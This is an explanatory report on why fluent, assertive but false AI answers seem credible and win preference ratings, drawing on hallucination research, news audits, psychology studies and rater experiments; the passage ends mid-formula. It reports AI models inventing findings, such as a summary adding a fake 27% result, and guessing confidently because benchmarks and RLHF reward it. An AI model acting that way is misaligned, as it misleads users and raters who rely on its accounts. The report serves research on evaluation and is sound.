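# Fluent but Factually Wrong AI Answers: Why People Like Them and How Raters Check Accuracy

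## What a fluent but wrong answer is and who judges it

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them to answer questions, summarise documents and report the news. Some of the answers are false, and these tend to look like the true ones, with sound grammar, a confident tone and specific details. Researchers often call them hallucinations. Shao (2025) defines hallucinations in *New sources of inaccuracy?* as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. They can occur without anyone intending them. These errors matter for training as well as for readers, because companies use people's judgements of answers to shape their models, and a judge who misses an error may reward it.

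In April 2026 the academic Sam Illingworth asked Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth (2026) recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the paper describes workshops in Manchester and Bristol where people with mental health needs, refugees and people seeking asylum wrote poems about environmental change. Illingworth and Jack then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory. The figure of 27% appears nowhere in the paper, and the summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

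Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and easy to read a text is, and assertiveness is how confidently it states its claims. Neither depends on whether the text is true. The summary was very fluent and assertive. It read like the abstract of a journal article and used the word "proved", which expressed no doubt. It also gave an exact percentage, which Illingworth says makes a sentence feel checked.

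Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true of the world, and support is whether a given document backs a claim. The summary of Illingworth's paper failed on both, because it attributed a claim to the paper that the paper does not contain. An answer can also fail on only one. Poetry may well help people remember things, and if it does, "poetry helps memory" is true even though Illingworth's paper does not support it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found the opposite case in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), their study of news answers. Microsoft's Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article backed the claim, so anyone judging the answer on support alone would have passed it, even though the information was nearly twenty years out of date.

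The wording of the poetry summary did not reveal the error. As the paper's author, Illingworth recognized it, but another reader would have needed to consult the paper. Illingworth estimates that, with the paper open, checking one figure takes about two minutes and reading around it takes perhaps ten. At two minutes per claim, checking an answer with thirty checkable claims takes an hour.

Illingworth also reports that newer models have more or less stopped inventing references, and that the usual fault now is overclaiming, where the summary of a real source goes further than the source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. This is an improvement, but overclaims are harder to catch because the checker has to read the source instead of just searching to see whether it exists.

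### Why models produce such answers

Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, partly explains why a model can write well and still get facts wrong. In this stage, the model learns to predict words from a very large amount of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every document in the training text were true. A model learns grammar and spelling well because their patterns recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. It has learned what a birthday looks like in a sentence, so it will supply a date even if the date is wrong.

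The proof compares generating text with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can be used as a classifier that accepts texts above a probability threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the classifier must often misjudge them, so the model must often generate errors. The result describes an idealised setting and assumes the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Later training can break that match, and a model can always avoid these errors by declining to answer.

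Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models don't say "I don't know" more often because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of ten questions. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing on all ten scores two points on average, while answering "I don't know" every time scores zero. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores minus six on average, and "I don't know" still scores zero. With a deduction of *L* points per error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a one-point deduction and 75% for a three-point deduction.

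Most tests deduct nothing for wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the results of two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy by two points, but deducting a point per error would put the newer model ahead, with a score of minus 4 against minus 51.

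The same incentive can discourage developers from using a method that reduces wrong answers. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because some of the discarded answers had been correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore see a decline. The experiment shows what the tests reward, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in released products comes from that reward, and other causes may matter as much.

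Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) reported on a study by the Open Data Institute, a British research body, that compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots rarely said they didn't know and attempted every query, even when the result was incomplete or wrong.

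### Who judges the answers

Users judge answers all the time, mostly without checking them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Companies also employ raters, whom some papers call annotators, labellers or evaluators, to judge AI answers for training or evaluation. These raters may know no more about the subject than the user does. Experts such as the journalists in the EBU study can recognise errors that other readers miss, but their time is scarce. Increasingly, a language model, called an LLM judge, replaces the human judge. It is cheap and fast, but it can miss errors as human readers do. Kalai and colleagues note that benchmarks graded by language models may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

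Companies use ratings to train a model in the second stage of building it, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes as shaping it "toward helpful, instruction-following behavior". The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This preference rating includes no separate score for accuracy. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. It then uses the reward model to score many of the language model's answers, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Accuracy affects this process only as far as the raters' choices reflect it. If a rater prefers the 27% summary to a duller, correct one, the reward model learns from that choice like any other. RLHF can still improve accuracy, and Kalai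 and colleagues cite work in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Many raters would recognise those falsehoods, but they are probably less likely to spot an invented figure from an obscure paper. Later experiments have tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing.

### How often current systems err

Published error rates for 2025 and 2026 range from a few per cent to 90%, mainly because the audits used different questions and counted different faults. In the EBU study, one of the largest news audits, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This widely quoted figure covers five criteria, including whether an answer gave enough context and whether it separated opinion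 from fact. The most common problem was sourcing, a category close to what this report means by support, with significant issues in 31% of answers. 20% of answers had significant issues with factual accuracy, which included misquotation.

The four products differed most on sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of its answers and none of the others exceeded 24%. Their accuracy was similar, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Many of the errors were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death. The models tested are now old, and ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o. In the BBC's share of the data, the proportion of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% in December 2024 to 25% about six months later.

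A newer audit shows how much a failure rate can depend on what counts as failure. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the election answers failed.

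Other auditors deliberately try to elicit false answers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tests whether chatbots repeat them. They did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that some prompts were neutral, but others assumed the false claim was true or tried to bypass the model's safeguards, so the 35% rate can't be applied to ordinary conversations. A year later, NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. Because the two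 tests used different questions, this is only weak evidence that the models had improved.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and reported in August 2026 that several models had answered with misinformation. Some of the wrong answers concerned claims the charity had already written about. The result is a poor guide to how chatbots handle ordinary questions, because falsehoods were spreading on these topics before the test.

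The few per cent at the other end of the range come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

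The errors in this test are wrong answers to elementary puzzles, and visual perception accounted for 73% of them. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from seeds that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot misstates a date or a research finding. The difference between answering correctly once and doing so every time is of more general interest. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, it will be right four times out of four only about 89% of the time. A rater who finds one answer correct therefore cannot assume that the next user to ask the same question will get a correct answer too.

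## Why well-written and confident text seems true

Someone who does not know a subject and does not look it up can judge an answer only by the answer itself. In decades of research before language models could write well, psychologists found that people making such judgements rely on cues such as how easy a statement is to read and how sure its author seems. These cues often work when the author is a person, because people who write clearly and confidently about a subject often know it. But a language model can write just as clearly and confidently when it is wrong.

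### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease a person feels in taking in information. Fluency as defined earlier is a property of the text, and fluent text usually produces processing fluency. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether this feeling of ease influences belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance.

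The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies that showed participants statements in high and low colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

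The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People process a statement more easily when they have met it before, and they tend to rate it as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. For news headlines it was only 0.17. The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. But repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, which reading a polished answer once would not do. These studies therefore support only indirectly the idea that AI answers seem true because they are easy to process.

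*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to believe an aphorism when it rhymed. "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly." Reber and Unkelbach also suggest that a sentence may feel easy to read because it resembles sentences the reader has met before, though they knew of little research on whether this affects belief. If it does, a birthday invented by a model would seem more believable because the model writes it in the same form as a real one.

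Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is reasonable to use ease as a sign of truth if most of the statements people meet are true. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds that a fluent claim is true = odds that any claim is true × *P*(fluent | true) / *P*(fluent | false)

Suppose half of a person's claims are true, and the person writes smoothly about 90% of the true ones but only 30% of the false ones. Smooth writing is then three times as common among the true claims as among the false ones, so a smooth claim has a 75% chance of being true. If a language model writes smoothly about everything, smooth writing is equally common among its true and false claims, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

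Reber and Unkelbach also assume a ratio of one for repeated statements, so their conclusion depends entirely on how many statements are true to begin with. The same reasoning partly excuses people who trust chatbots. If 90% of a chatbot's claims are true, a user who believes all of them will be right 90% of the time. But smoothness cannot help anyone, including a rater checking for errors, find the false 10%.

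People can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) had participants practice with statements they knew to be true or false. When the easy-to-read statements were always false, participants later judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Chatbot users get less feedback to learn from, because most rarely check an answer. The lesson would also be less clear, because polish doesn't indicate whether an AI answer is true or false.

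In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition. Asking them to judge each statement's truth when they first read it reduced the effect to 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. If this carries over to AI answers, asking raters to judge the truth of each claim as they read will help more than reminding them that models make mistakes. But most of these experiments used short trivia statements, and the benefit of judging early seems to fade after about two days.

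### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising did so about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University, where Stone taught. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

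The assumption that confident people are right has some basis. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note that confidence and accuracy often go together, although the link can be weak. People who are confidently wrong also risk their reputation when others find out. In the first of the paper's two experiments, 184 people guessed the weights of strangers in photographs with help from an adviser who was either confident (95% sure on average) or unconfident (30% sure). Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong.

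In the second experiment, participants either could not find out how accurate the adviser had been or had to pay to do so. Confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right, and the more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's record. This is closer to reading an AI answer, which people can check but only by spending time on it. An assertive tone could therefore make an error more believable and make readers less likely to look for it.

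A chatbot's tone is a poor guide because training shapes it separately from the facts, and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Some readers may resist confidence better than others. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a higher "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. These are different traits, so both results may hold, but a company could not safely assume that thoughtful raters will discount an assertive tone.

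### Length, detail and long words

A long and detailed answer can look as if it took work. This is a sensible inference about people, who have usually had to look up or remember the names, dates and percentages they give. But a language model can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one, as the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper showed.

Research on advisers supports part of this explanation. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite evidence that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates. But precision is only one kind of detail, and a precise estimate can be very short. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) lists other signs of work that models reproduce, including definitions, distinctions, counterarguments and qualifications, so even a careful-sounding caveat may be weak evidence that the answer is well founded.

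Elaborate wording can make a writer less impressive. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% said they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then gave 71 students excerpts from applications for graduate study in English and asked them to rate, from −7 to 7, whether they would admit the applicant. The original excerpts averaged 0.67. Versions with a third of their nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by the longest synonyms in a thesaurus averaged −0.17, and versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

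The thesaurus may simply have made the writing worse, so Oppenheimer did the reverse with a sociology abstract, replacing its long words with short ones. Readers rated the author of the simpler version as more intelligent (4.80 versus 4.26 on a seven-point scale). These experiments had between 27 and 85 participants, and some of the evidence is statistically weak. The paper describes the main comparison in the admissions experiment as significant, but the figures it reports give a *p*-value of about 0.09.

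Oppenheimer's readers rated authors as less intelligent when they used long words. This fits the fluency account, because long words are harder to read, and it counts against the idea that people believe whatever sounds learned. Readers' cues can also mislead them about human writing, since Oppenheimer cites research in which students who used more long words had higher test scores. If the same holds for AI answers, the most convincing errors will be in plain, clear prose. However, the experiments measured opinions of an author's intelligence, not whether readers believed the text.

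In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an excerpt in either normal print or the faint, streaky print of a printer low on toner. Those with the bad print rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 versus 4.0). Oppenheimer attributed this to overcorrection, because the students could see why the text was hard to read. Readers who know that a chatbot polishes everything might likewise discount the polish, but some could overcorrect and distrust accurate text because it is well written.

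### Beliefs about machines

People may also trust an answer because a computer produced it. Putting too much trust in automated recommendations is called automation bias. Some trust in machines makes sense, since a calculator does arithmetic more reliably than most people and has no stake in the result. But a chatbot generates its answers from patterns learned from human writing, and can repeat errors from that writing or introduce new ones.

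If automation bias is at work, readers should believe a text more when it is labelled as machine-written, whereas the label should make no difference if only ease of reading matters. Readers who distrust machines would believe the labelled text less, so an average across readers could hide effects in both directions.

### The epistemia argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) includes these findings in a broader argument about "epistemia", a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". People with this condition feel they know something without having judged it for themselves. A chatbot gives readers less reason to compare sources than a search engine does, because it returns one finished answer instead of a list of documents.

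The empirical part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument is that people treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and AI answers can have both while being wrong. They therefore expect a gap between how accurate an answer is and how accurate it seems. The older experiments support the claim about credibility, although some of the effects are small. The paper does not measure the gap among chatbot users.

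Quattrociocchi describes a related experiment in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, while the people referred to facts, past events and experience. The experiment provides evidence about how models judge sources, but it did not test whether readers mistake fluency for knowledge. A model's written justification also may not describe how it reached its rating.

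Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation as a random walk, in which the model draws each step from its next-word probabilities. They conclude that models have no beliefs, cannot track their own reliability and cannot withhold judgement. The random walk is a fair description of how a model chooses words, but it doesn't describe how the model computes the probabilities, and that computation might well use information about what is true.

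Evidence from Kalai and colleagues also counts against the strongest form of these claims. Their proof uses a model's probabilities to sort true statements from false ones, which can work where there is a pattern to learn. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's refusals mostly replaced wrong answers, which is hard to explain if the model had no information about when it was likely to be wrong. Whether such information amounts to belief is a philosophical question, but the warning to readers applies either way, because a person can still mistake a fluent error for a fact.

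Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that epistemia persists when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the judgement. Reber and Unkelbach instead follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to true beliefs. On that view, someone who relies on an accurate chatbot may be as justified as someone who relies on a good encyclopaedia. The dispute matters less for raters, because their job is to judge the answers.

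The sources differ on where the problem lies. The 2025 paper calls epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk, while the Scientific American article calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. If the article is right, better habits could reduce the problem without any change to the models. *Beyond Epistemia* accepts that there is a danger but says it arises when generated text is separated from the work of interpreting and verifying it.

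### Not noticing and not minding

People can prefer a wrong answer because they don't notice the error, or because they notice it but value something else more. A rater who chose the summary with the 27% figure might have believed the figure, or might have known it was wrong and still preferred the summary because it was short and clear. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) considers both how errors stay hidden and how people tolerate them. In the study, evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds.

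In a chapter on fluency, Schwarz argues that ease of processing makes things seem both true and beautiful. Good writing could therefore hide an error from one rater and make the answer more enjoyable for another who notices the error. A preference rating records the same choice in both cases, so a reward model trained on it can't learn whether the rater missed the error or just enjoyed the writing.

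Raters who miss errors may need more time, expert knowledge or a document to check against, while raters who see the errors and do not mind need clearer instructions about how much accuracy should count, or a separate question about it. Researchers can test which is happening by pointing out the errors and letting raters choose again. Raters who keep their choice probably did not mind the errors. Those who switch may have missed them, or may have taken the correction as a hint that accuracy was supposed to matter.

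Some raters suspect that a figure is wrong but decide that checking it is not worth two minutes. Participants in Sah and colleagues' second experiment faced a similar choice when they had to pay for an adviser's record. Paying raters for the time they spend checking might help, whereas telling them that accuracy matters would not compensate them for that time.

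## What people choose when they compare answers

Since 2023, researchers have asked people to compare AI answers that differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout. The results give some idea of how much accuracy affects raters' overall judgements. In one set of experiments, researchers also told people what was false before they chose.

### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single overall score reflects the faults in a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error,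 including factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, irrelevance, repetition and inconsistency with the request. Each request for a summary included the article, so a summary that is inconsistent with the request is close to one that its source doesn't support.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, probably because they were rare in these texts.

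Factual errors may have a small weight because the people scoring quality missed them or cared little about them, or because the people marking errors marked the wrong texts. Agreement among the markers was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Unreliable marks make the measured effect of an error on quality scores smaller than its true effect, so the true gap between the effects of refusals and factual errors may be smaller than the regression estimate.

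The markers had little time to check facts, although their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The job paid £0.60 per pair of texts and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Illingworth estimated that checking a single figure takes two minutes.

First impressions also seem to have affected the marks. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. Crowdworkers marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

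The people who marked errors also gave an overall score, and nearly every kind of error correlated more strongly with their scores than with the first group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors makes people give those errors more weight. But part of the difference would have appeared anyway, because people's scores should match their own error marks better than someone else's.

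Researchers who plant errors themselves know which texts contain them. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors and others had bad spelling or grammar. Each type had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The major factual errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

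Judges saw two versions side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which predict how often one version will beat another:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R* is a version's rating, and a tie counts as half a win. The judges included 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts". The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

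| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

By the formula, crowdworkers would favour the long correct answer over the long answer with major errors only about 59% of the time, compared with about 83% for experts. Crowdworkers also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while experts clearly preferred the correct one. Experts penalised major factual errors more than brevity or bad grammar, so Wu and Aji's summary that judges rated factual errors more favourably than either is true only of the crowdworkers. The experts' ratings rest on only 200 comparisons, so small differences between those ratings mean little.

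Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowdworkers, who rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as accurate as short correct ones (963). It did help GPT-4, which also served as a judge. GPT-4 ranked long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones when it gave a single verdict, but reversed that order when it judged accuracy alone. Asking about accuracy separately therefore seems to help only judges who can recognise the errors and make the effort to look for them.

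### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on 1,500 new outputs to see whether tone affects how many errors people find. For some of the outputs, they gave the model an extra instruction that the crowdworkers didn't see. They told it either to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

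An instruction could change the number of errors as well as the tone, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. They excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
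| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The rate of errors that crowdworkers found was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive answers. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

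The researchers' figures are rough because the 300 outputs were split among five versions. Each percentage comes from about 60 answers, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only about eight answers. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' rates were lower than the researchers' in every version, and the gap widened as the tone grew more assertive, which the confidence heuristic would predict. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

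Another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence because they changed the tone of the same models. Assertive versions scored slightly higher for quality than the ordinary ones, and cautious versions scored lowest.

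Even so, the instructions changed more than tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe under the cautious instruction, Cohere's Command 52B model explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater had good reason to mark that down. Command 52B also sounded less assertive than Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways.

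Other groups of raters have shown less preference for an authoritative tone. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) used software to measure the style of answers in three public datasets of human preferences, comparing only pairs that were similar in meaning. In one dataset, more authoritative answers were less likely to win, but more persuasive answers were more likely to. In the other two, neither quality had a reliable effect, and people favoured answers richer in information. The effect of tone may therefore depend on who is choosing and how researchers measure tone.

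### Choosing when the falsehoods are known

If raters choose a wrong answer only because they miss the error, pointing it out should change their choice. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 300 American crowdworkers, who each compared five pairs of ChatGPT answers.

In the first experiment, the two answers in each pair had the same wording, including the same falsehoods. One was plain text. In the other, true statements were bold and underlined, and false ones were grey and crossed out. People chose the plain version in 223 of 370 cases, or 60%.

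A second group was given the same choice, but then had to say whether a sentence from the version they picked was true, false or not factual. Those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The plain version's share fell to 51%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

Both versions contained falsehoods, so these two experiments do not show that people prefer them. Participants said the marked text was more convenient for checking facts but the plain text looked neater. A page full of bold, underlining and crossed-out words is hard to read, and more people might have preferred the marked text if the errors had been marked more discreetly. The lower figure in the second group suggests that people accept some clutter when they have a use for the information.

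Layout less easily explains the results of the other two experiments, which used ChatGPT's answers to questions about events too recent for it to have information about. One answer included a caveat that it might not have the information, and the other confidently gave false information. The instructions described both kinds of answer, so participants could tell them apart, but they still chose the false one in 247 of 355 cases (70%). A new group that also had to judge whether a sentence was true chose the false answer in 68% of cases.

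Low stakes may partly explain this. The participants had not asked the questions and would not use the answers, and they earned $0.50 for about three minutes' work. Neither answer gave them the facts, but the false one at least looked like an answer. They had to judge a sentence afterwards, but this hardly raised the stakes, because 85% of those who chose the falsehood judged the sentence correctly and avoided the wait. People who needed to act on the information might choose differently.

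Some participants may also have paid little attention. In the second experiment, 47 of the 183 people's choices of the marked version led to a wrong verdict on the test sentence, although the marking on the screen showed the right one. In the last experiment, participants rated the idea that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect at 1.25 out of 5 on average, yet most of their choices were for incorrect information. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who believe in healthy food but choose junk food. Careless reading could produce the same pattern, but only if the false answers were more appealing at a glance, since purely random choices would have split evenly.

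The statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each person made five. If everyone had chosen the same way all five times, the 60% preference for plain text would no longer be significant, but the 70% and 68% preferences for the falsehood still would be. It is therefore fairly secure that many people in this setting will pick a known falsehood over an admission of ignorance. The options did not include a correct answer, so the finding does not show that people would pick a falsehood over one.

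### Programmers who could test the answers

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. By their count, 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

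The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's, and ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

That last figure is less striking given that ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Someone who picked its answers at random would have chosen a wrong one about 63% of the time. Programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in only about 20 of the study's 56 pairs, too few to show that they found its wrong answers more attractive than its right ones. The study does show that errors often didn't put programmers off.

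The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they had the tools to test them. In interviews, seven said that logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had led them to believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Taste also affected their preferences. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one of them said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Two preferred the casual style of the human answers.

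These programmers gave accuracy more weight than the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study seem to have. They knew something about the subject, and a program that doesn't run is clear evidence of an error. But they were still short of time, averaging five questions in 20 minutes, or about two minutes for each answer.

### Public voting and style control

The largest collections of preferences come from websites where anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, *β*, and assumes that

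*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B))

A regression finds the model strengths that best fit the votes. If voters like long answers, a model can raise its estimated strength by writing longer ones, whether or not they are correct.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the difference in strength, so that the formula becomes

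*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*))

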